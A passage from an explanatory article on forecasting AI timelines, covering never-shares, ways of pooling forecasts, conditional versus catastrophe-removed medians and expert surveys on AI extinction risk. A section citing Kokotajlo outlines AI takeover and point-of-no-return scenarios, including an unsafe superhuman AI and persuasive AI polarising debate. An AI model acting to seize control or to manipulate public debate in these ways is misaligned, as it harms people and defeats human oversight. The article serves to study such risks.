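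Ordinary methods for this kind of data don't allow for cured patients. *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) notes that people who use them implicitly assume everyone would relapse if the study went on long enough. AI Impacts made the equivalent assumption about HLMI when it fitted gamma curves, which all approach 100%.

Putter and Andersen think doctors should rarely use cure models, and their main reason also applies to AI timelines. A patient who never relapses may have died of something else. They analysed 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that treated the patients who died without relapsing as if they had left the study put the chance of being cured at 84% for patients aged 30 or under and 87% for older ones. The difference was not statistically significant,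 but it suggested that older patients did slightly better. When Putter and Andersen counted relapse and death as competing risks, older patients turned out to be far more likely to die before relapsing. A "never" share that combines bans with extinction can mislead in the same way, and forecasting each cause separately avoids this.

Their other objection is that a curve can seem to have levelled off when it hasn't. They simulated 5,000 patients who would all eventually have the event, but whose risk rose and fell in waves. When they stopped observing while the risk was low, a cure model estimated that about 55% of the patients were cured. The estimate fell to 25% when they observed for more than twice as long. In fact none were cured, and the standard statistical tests had supported the wrong conclusion both times. Someone who looked at the history of AI during a long lull in research could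 make the same mistake.

Doctors can estimate the proportion of patients who are cured because they have many patients to count. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) recommends using cure models to describe that proportion, since they are poorly suited to classifying individual patients. AI research has only one history, so nobody can estimate *q* by counting how often civilisations fail to reach the milestone. A forecaster has to estimate it from arguments about bans, technical limits and catastrophes. *G* may also differ from the timeline she would give if catastrophe were impossible, because slow research leaves more time for a catastrophe to come first.

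### When some of the group say "never"

Combining several people's forecasts raises a further problem, because some of them may have no median to combine. Suppose that five forecasters all accept the exponential *G* with a median of 15 years and disagree only about the never share:

| Forecaster | Never share | Years until the median |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 15.2 |
| Ben | 5% | 16.2 |
| Chloe | 10% | 17.5 |
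| Dev | 30% | 27.1 |
| Eva | 60% | never |

When the five answers are ranked with "never" after every date, Chloe's is in the middle, so the group's median is 17.5 years. The answers can't be averaged without changing or omitting Eva's. Leaving her out gives an average of 19 years, with no sign that it excludes the person who most doubts that the milestone will come. Entering her answer as 100 million years gives an average of 20 million years.

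A third approach is to average the five probabilities for each year and read the median from the resulting curve. The average never share is 21.2%, so the group's curve levels off at 78.8% and reaches 50% after 21.8 years. The group's never share under this method is the average of its members' never shares, whatever the shapes of their curves. The median also depends on how strongly Eva doubts success. If she raised her never share from 60% to 95%, the group's median would move to 25.8 years, while the ranking method would still give 17.5.

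Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) compare these ways of averaging for epidemic forecasts in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. Averaging the probabilities for each date produces a linear opinion pool, and averaging the dates at each probability produces a Vincent average. They argue that the choice should depend on what the disagreement between forecasts means. The opinion pool, which preserves the disagreement, suits forecasts that describe different possible futures. The Vincent average suits forecasts that are noisy measurements of the same thing, whose errors should cancel out.

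A disagreement over whether the milestone will ever come looks much more like a disagreement about possible futures. The Vincent average also handles "never" badly. The group has a 50% year only if every member has one, so a single doubter can remove it, and the group's never share is in effect the largest of any member's. The opinion pool, for its part, tends to be too uncertain when the individual forecasts are already good. Taking the median of the probabilities for each year can correct for this, and in most cases it gives the same result as taking the median of the dates. Adamczewski chose the median for the AI Impacts data only because those two results agree, and he had very low confidence that it was an improvement on averaging the probabilities. The median is a reasonable choice for a headline date, but the average is better for the never share, because the median for these five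 people would be 10%, which doesn't show that one of them thinks success is unlikely.

In a survey at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. If "never" is ranked last, the median answer is "more than 50 years". At least 12 more people would have had to switch to "never" to make that the median.

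Those results appear in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In their own survey, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when HLMI, which they defined as the ability to do most human professions, would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Each question had a box marked "never". Two people ticked it for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages and reported a median of 2075 for the 90% year. If they also left them out of the medians, and all 170 people answered, counting "never" as later than any date would move the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers. The 50% median, 2040, would hardly change, because only seven people ticked the box.

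The ticks also give a minimum for the never share. Someone who says the probability will never reach 90% must have a never share of at least 10%, so 28 people, or 16.5%, had one that large. The seven who ticked the box for 50% had a never share of at least half. The question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so they were probably thinking mostly of technical obstacles rather than catastrophes. The people who gave a year for 90% had a never share of at most 10%, which would delay the median by at most two and a half years in the exponential example.

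In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some researchers typed "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years. The survey team replaced these answers with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to the results. One would expect this when averaging probabilities, because an answer of 100 million years adds almost nothing to the milestone's probability in 2050 or 2100, and neither does an answer of a billion years. But the number greatly affects an average of years. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the number of years until the automation of all occupations becomes 50% likely has a mean of about 784,000 and a median of 70. Eight answers of 100 million years in every thousand would be enough to produce a mean that large.

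Fitting a gamma curve can still erase a respondent's "never". A gamma curve cannot always match all three of a respondent's answers, and Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fitting method matched two and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The method could also ignore a 90% answer of "never". Adamczewski found that using curves that fit every answer exactly barely changed the combined results, so the ignored answers probably have little effect on the published median. But they make the top of the published curve an unreliable estimate of how likely AI researchers think it is that HLMI will never come.

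## Does "assuming no catastrophe comes first" mean the same as "if catastrophes could not happen"?

The two phrases describe different forecasts, whose dates can be decades apart. "Assuming no catastrophe comes first" describes a conditional forecast, and "if catastrophes could not happen" describes a catastrophe-removed one. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018), a LessWrong post, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant complained that people often ask for the conditional forecast when they want the catastrophe-removed one.

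### Alice's three medians

Garrabrant gives the example of Alice, a forecaster who worries about AGI and about a nuclear war that would cause extinction. If war were impossible, she would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. If AGI were impossible, she would think the same about war. The two dates are independent, so learning one would not change her forecast of the other. Whichever event comes first prevents the other, and statisticians call such events competing risks.

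With war removed, Alice's median for AGI is 50 years. To find her other two medians, let *t* be the time from now in centuries. AGI can arrive at time *t* only if war hasn't happened by then, which has a probability of 1 − *t*. Adding up these chances from now until *t* gives her all-inclusive forecast:

*F*(*t*) = *t* − *t*²/2

This reaches 50% only when *t* = 1, so her all-inclusive median is 100 years. AGI comes before war in half of her futures, and dividing *F* by one half gives her conditional forecast:

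*G*(*t*) = 2*t* − *t*²

Setting 2*t* − *t*² equal to 0.5 gives *t* ≈ 0.29, so her conditional median is about 29 years. Garrabrant's post gives 33 years, which is the mean of this distribution rather than its median. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, since 29 is even further from 50 than 33 is.

Alice could therefore truthfully answer 29, 50 or 100 years without changing her mind about anything. To see why the condition favours early dates, suppose she imagines 1,600 futures in proportion to her probabilities:

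| Years from now | AGI would arrive if war were impossible | AGI arrives before war | Share of all futures where AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 400 | 350 | 44% |
| 25–50 | 400 | 250 | 31% |
| 50–75 | 400 | 150 | 19% |
| 75–100 | 400 | 50 | 6% |

War prevents AGI in only 50 of the 400 futures where research would succeed in the first 25 years, because war has had little time to happen. It prevents AGI in 350 of the 400 where research would succeed in the last 25 years. Leaving out the futures that end in war therefore removes mostly late dates for AGI. Someone who hears "29 years" may think Alice expects fast research, but the early date partly reflects how likely she thinks war is.

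### How the gap depends on the risk

Alice is an extreme case, because half of her futures end in war. A less pessimistic forecaster might give AGI a constant rate of 5% a year and catastrophe a constant rate of 1% a year. If *a* is the rate for AGI and *c* the rate for catastrophe, the all-inclusive forecast is

*F*(*t*) = *a*/(*a* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *c*)*t*))

The fraction at the front is the chance that AGI ever arrives, here five in six. The rest is the conditional forecast, which rises at the combined rate of 6% a year. This gives a conditional median of 11.6 years and an all-inclusive median of 15.3 years. With catastrophe removed, AGI has only its own rate of 5%, and the median is 13.9 years. The table keeps that rate fixed and changes the risk of catastrophe:

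| Catastrophe rate per year | Never share | Conditional median | Catastrophe-removed median | All-inclusive median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 13.7 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 1% | 17% | 11.6 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| 3% | 38% | 8.7 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.9 | 13.9 | never |

A higher risk of catastrophe makes the conditional median earlier and the all-inclusive median later. A forecaster who became much more worried about nuclear war, but changed no other belief, would report an earlier conditional date for AGI.

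When the never share is only 1%, the three medians are within about ten weeks of each other. So the wording hardly affects a forecaster's answer if the premise rules out only destruction by AI before success and she thinks that very unlikely. The wording matters more when the premise also rules out wars, pandemics and the collapse of civilisation.

In the formula for a fixed never share, *G* has to be the conditional curve. At the 1% rate, using the catastrophe-removed curve would give a median of 18.3 years instead of 15.3. Multiplying that curve by five-sixths would be wrong because it reduces the chances of early and late dates by the same proportion, while catastrophe tends to prevent the late ones.

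### Resampling and reweighting

Garrabrant proposed a procedure that gives Alice's 50 years without asking her to imagine a world where war is impossible. Alice draws a future at random from her probabilities. Suppose it ends in war in year 40. She then draws again, accepting only a future in which neither AGI nor war has happened by year 40. If AGI arrives in year 70 of the new future, she records 70. If war comes first, in year 60, she draws another future in which neither has happened by year 60, and continues this way until she reaches AGI. After many repetitions, the median of the years she records is 50.

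Ordinary conditioning uses the same procedure but doesn't require the replacement to be intact at the date of the war. A future with a war in year 40 could then be replaced by one with AGI in year 5. Each replacement starts again from today, so AGI has another chance to arrive early, and war could again come before a late arrival.

One commenter suggested keeping only the futures where AGI comes first and giving each a different weight. As worded, the weight was the inverse of the probability of war before AGI arrives. That would make the bias worse, because war is least likely before the earliest dates and those futures would get the largest weights. The weight that works is

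1 / P(no war before *t*)

Alice gives an 80% chance that no war happens before year 20, so a future in which AGI arrives that year gets a weight of 1.25. For year 80, the chance is 20% and the weight is 5, because only one in five such futures reaches that year without a war, and each one that does has to count as five. These weights bring the 350, 250, 150 and 50 futures in Alice's table back to 400 each, and her median returns to 50 years.

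Medical statisticians do the same thing to estimate how many patients would die of prostate cancer if nobody died of heart disease. They treat a patient who dies of heart disease as censored, meaning that they can no longer observe when the patient would have died of cancer. They then give extra weight to similar patients who remain, a method called inverse probability of censoring weighting. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) examines what happens when researchers use this method to answer a different question from the one they meant to ask. Part of the resulting bias is the difference between the true answers to the two questions, which the paper calls "estimand error". More data can't remove that difference, just as a larger survey of AI experts couldn't turn a median that assumes no catastrophe comes first into the median if catastrophes could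 not happen.

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes "risk under elimination of competing events", which corresponds to a catastrophe-removed forecast, from "risk without elimination", which corresponds to an all-inclusive one. Some statisticians object to removing competing events at all. *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (Andersen and Keiding, 2010) proposes three principles, including "Do not condition on the future", which a conditional forecast breaks, and "Stick to this world", which a catastrophe-removed forecast breaks.

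Forecasters may still have good reasons to imagine a world where catastrophes could not happen. Garrabrant thought asking about that world was more useful for discussion because it helps people find the source of a disagreement. For example, two people can compare their views on AI research without first agreeing about nuclear war.

### When war and AI share causes

Garrabrant's procedure works for Alice because her two dates are independent. One commenter doubted that the real dates are independent, since military conflict raises the risk of nuclear war and also drives technology. For example, ENIAC, an early computer, calculated artillery firing tables and ran simulations for nuclear weapons. Another commenter pointed out that it isn't clear what the procedure measures if the dates are connected.

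Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be tense or calm. In a tense world, rival governments race to build AI, so AGI arrives at a rate of 10% a year and war at 5%. In a calm world, AGI arrives at a rate of 2% a year and war never happens. If war were impossible but the rivalry continued, her median for AGI would be 14.1 years. Garrabrant's procedure gives 16.7 years because it replaces a tense future that ended in war with any future still intact at that date. Most of those futures are calm, so their research is slower. To get 14.1 years, she would have to replace the tense future with another tense one, or calculate each weight from the chance that a world of the same kind avoids war.

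Young and colleagues state the general condition, which they call untestable. Once researchers have accounted for everything they measured up to a given time, knowing whether the competing event happens must not help them predict what would have happened without it.

Even perfect records of when and how animals died could not, on their own, show how long they would have lived if only one cause of death existed. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a date on which each cause would have killed it if the others did not exist, but an observer sees only the earliest date and its cause. Tsiatis proved that these observations fit infinitely many combinations of the hidden dates. One of those combinations always treats the causes as independent, so even if a model that assumes independence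 fits the data, that is no evidence that the causes are independent. In one of his examples, two causes are linked, and the median survival time if only the first existed would be 6.9 units, but wrongly assuming independence would give 4.7.

Published forecasts have the same problem. A second forecaster might think that war and AGI are independent, yet agree with the first on the chance in each year that AGI comes first and the chance that war does. Her median with catastrophes removed would be 16.7 years instead of 14.1, but the two forecasters' published curves would be identical. Anyone who wants to know what a forecaster expects in a world without catastrophes has to ask her directly.

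Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which data on individuals' characteristics overcome the problem. AI forecasters have no such data because they can observe only one civilisation.

Some limits hold whatever the connection between the two dates. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Peterson with the tightest possible bounds at each date. Provided that removing war doesn't change the futures where AGI came first anyway, these are

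P(AGI first, by *t*) ≤ P(AGI by *t* without war) ≤ P(AGI or war by *t*)

The lower bound holds because every future where AGI arrives by *t* and before war would also have AGI by *t* without war. The upper bound holds because if AGI would have arrived by *t* without war, either it did arrive by *t* or war came first. The catastrophe-removed median must therefore lie between the median time to whichever event comes first and the all-inclusive median. For rates of 5% and 1%, it lies between 11.6 and 15.3 years.

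These bounds are narrow when catastrophe is unlikely. The imaginary forecaster with a median of 2042 sees a 3% chance that a catastrophe of any kind comes before the milestone. Her curve rises by almost three percentage points a year around the median, so removing those catastrophes could move her median earlier by at most about a year, even if war and AI research are closely connected.

### When a setback becomes a catastrophe

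Another commenter on Garrabrant's post asked when people will first set foot on another planet, and imagined a disaster that would delay the mission. The longer the delay, the later the expected date. But once the disaster is severe enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes the futures where it happens, and the expected date suddenly becomes earlier.

The same thing can happen with AGI. Suppose that without a war, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, but there is a 40% chance that a war starts almost immediately and delays it. The medians are:

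| Effect of the war | Median for AGI, assuming no catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|
| Delays research by 10 years | 24 years |
| Delays research by 20 years | 28 years |
| Delays research by 30 years | 32 years |
| Ends research for good | 20 years |

A reader who saw only the last two answers might think the prospect of a worse war had brought AGI closer. Garrabrant's alternative doesn't solve this problem, although the commenter offered the planetary example as a further reason not to condition on the absence of catastrophes. A catastrophe-removed forecast also includes a 30-year delay and excludes a permanent end to research, so it drops just as abruptly from 32 years to 20. The all-inclusive median rises smoothly to 33 years. A forecaster could also avoid the abrupt drop by removing setbacks as well as catastrophes, but the forecast would then describe a world even less like the real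 one.

### What people answer in practice

Garrabrant suspected that most people asked for a forecast assuming no catastrophe comes first answer as if catastrophes could not happen. One commenter strongly agreed and expected new wording to make little difference to survey results, though he still supported the change. Another thought that people tend to have separate mental models of AGI and nuclear war, so many leave war out of their AGI forecasts whether or not they are told to. Others adjust for it carefully. A survey would then combine answers to two different questions.

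These are guesses about how people think, but they are plausible. To follow the conditional wording exactly, a respondent has to weight each possible AGI date by the chance of reaching it without a catastrophe, and few people would do that while filling in a form. A survey could test this by giving each wording to half its respondents. But if respondents thought catastrophe unlikely, the correct answers to the two wordings would be too close for the test to tell apart.

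### Removing a catastrophe that AI causes

A forecaster can fairly easily imagine a world without nuclear war, even if there are several ways to get there. Removing a catastrophe caused by AI is harder, because AI is also the technology whose progress the forecaster is trying to date. Young and colleagues raise a similar concern about medical studies that estimate what would happen if nobody died of other causes. Such an estimate has a clear meaning only if the researchers can say what would prevent those deaths, which they usually can't.

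"If AI could not destroy humanity first" might mean that developers find reliable ways to control their systems. That could bring the milestone closer, by making companies and governments more willing to use AI, or delay it, because the precautions take time. A second reading is that no AI before the milestone has dangerous abilities. Since some of those abilities, such as doing research, also help to build better AI, the milestone would probably come later. This reading also breaks the rule that the bounds above rely on, because it changes futures where AI would have reached the milestone without any catastrophe. A third reading changes the least. It leaves the systems as capable and as poorly controlled as before, and supposes that, through luck nobody could arrange, they don't kill anyone.

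Even under the third reading, destruction by AI may affect a forecast differently from war. Alice's war can happen at any time, so the longer AGI takes, the more likely war is to prevent it. An AI system may only become dangerous when it is almost at the milestone. Suppose the milestone would have a constant rate of 5% a year if AI could not destroy humanity, but in one future in ten, an AI kills everyone just before research would have succeeded, whenever that would have been. A slow future is then no more likely to end in destruction than a fast one. The conditional and catastrophe-removed medians are therefore both 13.9 years, so the two phrases refer to the same date in this case. The all-inclusive median is 16.2 years.

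Garrabrant's procedure would give the wrong answer here, a median of 15.4 years instead of 13.9. If an AI destroys humanity in year 12, the milestone was about to arrive, but the procedure replaces that future with any future still intact in year 12, where the milestone may be many years away. A forecaster who wants to correct for destruction by AI therefore has to decide whether the danger grows with time or with progress towards the milestone.

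### Choosing a date for a decision

An all-inclusive forecast suits someone who needs the chance that AGI will actually exist by a given year, such as an official deciding how much to spend on preparing for it. But it can mislead her about how to change that chance. Young and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer treatment that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. By the all-inclusive measure, it prevents deaths from prostate cancer. Similarly, a policy that made nuclear war more likely would reduce the chance of AGI by 2050 and might look like a successful way to slow AI down. Young and colleagues suggest reporting the effect on the competing event alongside the main result, which here would show the official that the policy had also raised the chance of war.

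A conditional forecast suits plans that matter only if AGI arrives. Suppose Alice is working on a way to make AGI safe, and her work will be useless if war comes first. In half of the futures where her work is useful, AGI arrives within 29 years, so if she plans to finish in 50, she will usually be late in those futures. Her catastrophe-removed median of 50 years is better for comparing her views on research with those of someone less afraid of war.

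People trying to prevent AI from destroying humanity need to know the time until AI research succeeds or AI destroys humanity, whichever comes first, because either would end their work. If AGI has a rate of 5% a year and destruction by AI a rate of 1%, the median time to the first of them is 11.6 years. Someone who used the all-inclusive median for AGI, 15.3 years, might start a 13-year project believing that she would probably finish in time, when she probably would not. The 11.6-year median equals the conditional median only because the two rates stay in the same proportion over time. Young and colleagues point out that combining two outcomes avoids having to imagine a world without either, but no longer answers a question about one of them alone. The 11.6-year median doesn't show how much of the combined risk comes from each outcome.

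Even that deadline may be too late. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people planning their careers should forecast the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He gives three examples of how this could happen before an AI controls the world. A company might have a superhuman AI that it cannot make safe, while competitors are about to build and release their own. Weaker systems might become so profitable that governments can no longer slow them down. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, but leave public debate so polarised that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. He quotes Ord's similar argument about existential risk in general, that people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it".

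The point of no return can come before or after the usual milestones. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Center on Long-Term Risk), Kokotajlo argues that it could come years before or after AI speeds up economic growth. He later reaffirmed the argument and added that the point of no return would probably come first. In his example of profitable but weak systems, research continues and may well reach human-level AI, so a timeline would count that future as a success. A forecaster could therefore think that AI has no chance of destroying humanity before the milestone, but that the last opportunity to prevent a later disaster will probably come before it.

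This makes the point of no return a better deadline than the milestone for people who want to reduce the risk, but it is much harder to date. A company can announce that its system has passed a test, but influence over the future may disappear without any single event marking the loss. Kokotajlo accepts that this influence could fade over several years, and that it may already have begun to.

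## What have surveys of AI experts asked about catastrophe?

Surveys of AI experts have usually asked about timelines and catastrophe in separate questions. Respondents estimate when AI research will succeed, assuming that no disaster interrupts it. They also estimate how likely AI is to cause extinction, often assuming that research has already succeeded. They have no place to report separately the chance that AI destroys humanity before research succeeds. A panel surveyed in 2026 made no assumption about disasters, so its answers are easier to turn into a forecast that accounts for them.

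### Polls before 2014

Müller and Bostrom quote a poll from about 1972 in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show intelligence "at adult human level", and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In his short account of the poll, Michie mentions no assumption about catastrophe in the question about dates.

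*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Respondents were asked when AI would be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, with the condition "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of those present. Another question was about the ultimate consequences of creating such AI, and many people gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

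Alexander Kruel interviewed experts for LessWrong in the same period. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and told them to assume "beneficial political and economic development" as well as no catastrophe that halts progress. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his questions. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), he interviewed 37 people, and 20 of them gave all three dates.

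Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", meaning AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. A later version of the question limited this to the next 100 years. Both versions assume someone builds such a system. Someone who answered 50% but saw a 10% chance of anyone building one would put the actual risk from such systems at 5%. Most of the numerical answers that AI Impacts quotes are 1% or lower, and one expert called the idea ludicrous.

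In one of the quoted answers, J. Storrs Hall considered extinction unlikely but not inconceivable. If it happened, he expected the cause to be an AI doomsday device that one military had built to deter others, after another military tried to call its bluff. Such a device would not need to be good at science or mathematics, so it could kill everyone before AI reached Kruel's milestone. But anyone who followed Kruel's instructions would have ignored this possibility when giving dates.

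In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people and received 170 replies. The recipients were participants in conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. The table shows the median years from all three polls.

| Poll | What respondents had to assume | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
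| Sandberg and Bostrom | "no global catastrophe halts progress" | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel | The same, and "beneficial political and economic development" | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The three assumptions differ. A war that slowed research for 15 years would not halt progress, so someone answering Sandberg and Bostrom could allow for the delay. The same war would surely be a "major negative disruption", so someone answering Müller and Bostrom should ignore it and give an earlier date. None of the three mentions AI as a possible cause of the catastrophe. They don't specify whether respondents should give a conditional forecast or imagine a world where catastrophes cannot happen.

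### What "never" means when catastrophe is ruled out

Sandberg and Bostrom ruled out global catastrophe in their question but still invited people to answer "never". This makes sense because human-level AI might prove impossible or too expensive, or people might decide not to build it. Whether a permanent ban is consistent with a survey's assumptions depends on the wording. It would be consistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's, but Müller and Bostrom's respondents might have considered a ban a disruption of science. Under Kruel's wording, it would depend on whether the respondent thought a ban was beneficial.

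In Sandberg and Bostrom's poll, two of the 35 replies implied that human-level AI would never come. Another three put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%, so they had no year by which it was 90% likely. The published medians appear to leave out replies without a year. If so, ranking those replies after every named date would move the median year for a 50% chance from 2050 to about 2054, and for a 90% chance from 2150 to about 2183. These estimates interpolate between the published medians and upper quartiles, since the new medians would fall at about the 53rd and 58th percentiles of the years people named.

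If all 170 people answered each question, the same correction would move Müller and Bostrom's median for the 50% date to about the 52nd percentile of the years respondents named, and their median for the 90% date to about the 60th. This correction matters most for their conclusion that experts think AI will very likely ("with 90% probability") reach human ability by 2075, because one in six respondents ticked "never" for the 90% date.

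Even that share may understate how many people doubted that HLMI would come. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. About 30 respondents (17.8%) chose the option "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant this literally should have ticked "never" for all three dates, but only two people ticked it for the 10% date. The others may have skipped the dates, misread the option or contradicted themselves.

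Some doubters declined to answer the surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 people who had not replied, to check whether such doubters were missing from the results, but received only three more answers, too few to tell. A decade later, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of its questions took an "existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume HLMI would exist. Such assumptions are legitimate in a survey, but they can drive away people who find them absurd, and those people are the most likely to have a large never share.

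### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It adopted Müller and Bostrom's assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption" for the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but not for a similar question about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

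| Survey | People who took part | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 participation figure comes from Slate Star Codex, which adds that the organisers approached 1,634 people. AI Impacts says almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. It collected the most recent answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's account of that survey doesn't mention any assumption about disruption, so its readers will probably take 2042 as a forecast that allows for disruption.

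The gap between the two dates is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several explanations, including that researchers expect major disruption to science. If that were the main reason, the gap would measure how much catastrophes and setbacks delay the milestone, something no other survey result shows.

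The shape of the two curves counts against this explanation. Adamczewski gives the years in which each 2023 curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The table compares the curves at three dates, using straight-line estimates for HLMI in 2037 and 2051. The last column shows the share of the HLMI futures that disruption would have to prevent or delay to explain the whole gap.

| By | HLMI, assuming no disruption | Every occupation, no assumption | Share that disruption would have to affect |
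|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | about 31% | 10% | about 68% |
| 2051 | about 52% | 20% | about 61% |
| 2110 | 80% | 50% | about 38% |

A permanent catastrophe would produce the opposite pattern. The share in the last column should grow, because a catastrophe has more time to happen before a late date than before an early one. Temporary setbacks could make the share shrink, but only if they were extremely likely and came very soon. Among respondents whom AI Impacts asked about fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, while the median chance of automating every occupation was 2%. Disruption could explain that difference only if a typical researcher thought disruption would almost certainly hold back AI within two decades.

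*Thousands of AI Authors* offers other explanations that fit the early gap better. Respondents answered questions about surgeons, truck drivers and other specific occupations before the question about all occupations, which may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be feasible. AI Impacts could test the role of disruption by adding the assumption of no major disruption to half of the questionnaires about occupations.

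Adamczewski argues that the questions about HLMI and full automation are about the same event and should contribute equally to a single result. Combining them this way gives a 50% chance by 2073. But half of the answers behind that date assume that science continues undisrupted and half don't, so the date is neither a forecast under that assumption nor a forecast without it. His proposal does address a real problem, since people tend to quote only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

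### Where the top of the curve comes from

AI Impacts' gamma curves hide any probability that respondents gave to a milestone never being reached. Half of the respondents had no way to state that probability, because they were asked for probabilities by set years, which for HLMI were only 10, 20 and 40 years away. Someone who gave HLMI a 10% chance within 40 years might have thought that it would otherwise never come, or that it would probably take two centuries.

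The curve for every occupation reaches 80% in 2843, but AI Impacts asked half of the respondents only about dates up to 50 years ahead, and their median probability at 50 years was 10%. Most of the curve's upper half therefore comes from the shape of the gamma distribution rather than from those respondents' predictions.

The fitting method handles small doubts especially poorly. It chooses the curve with the smallest squared errors, so a miss of five percentage points counts the same anywhere on the curve. Such a miss matters little when it moves an answer from 50% to 55%, but moving one from 94% to 99% cuts the respondent's doubt from 6% to 1%. Adamczewski found that the method fits more than 15% of responses extremely poorly, and he recommends one that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. But better fitting cannot reveal what chance people would give to "never" when AI Impacts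 asked them only about the next 40 years.

### The questions about extinction

Besides asking about the long-run effects of HLMI, AI Impacts gave each respondent in 2023 one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers were:

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming it exists | 9% | 5% |
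| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| "Future AI advances" cause it within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 19.4% | 10% |

The first two rows don't give a reliable estimate of how likely AI is to destroy humanity before HLMI. Only the second row can include such disasters, but the difference between the means is about 7%, which would be a very high probability, while the difference between the medians is zero.

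The last row suggests that the 7% mostly reflects how AI Impacts asked the questions. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the one in the second row. Yet its mean and median are both higher. AI Impacts randomly assigned different people to the two questions, with at least 661 in each group, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Mentioning a specific cause probably made disaster seem more likely. The question's format may also have lowered the first row, because respondents had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes instead of giving a single number for the worst. If wording alone can move answers by several percentage points, we can't subtract one answer from another to estimate a probability that may be 1% or less.

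Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey also told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, so its results cover only what happens after AI research succeeds. The mean probability of an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome was 18%. It was much higher among participants in the AGI conferences (24%) than among the most cited authors (8%).

The median probability of extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 survey, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump this much when fairly few people change their answers. Portfolio reports that, across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The organisers think the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less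 in the venues it sampled.

### Why the dates and the extinction risks can't be combined

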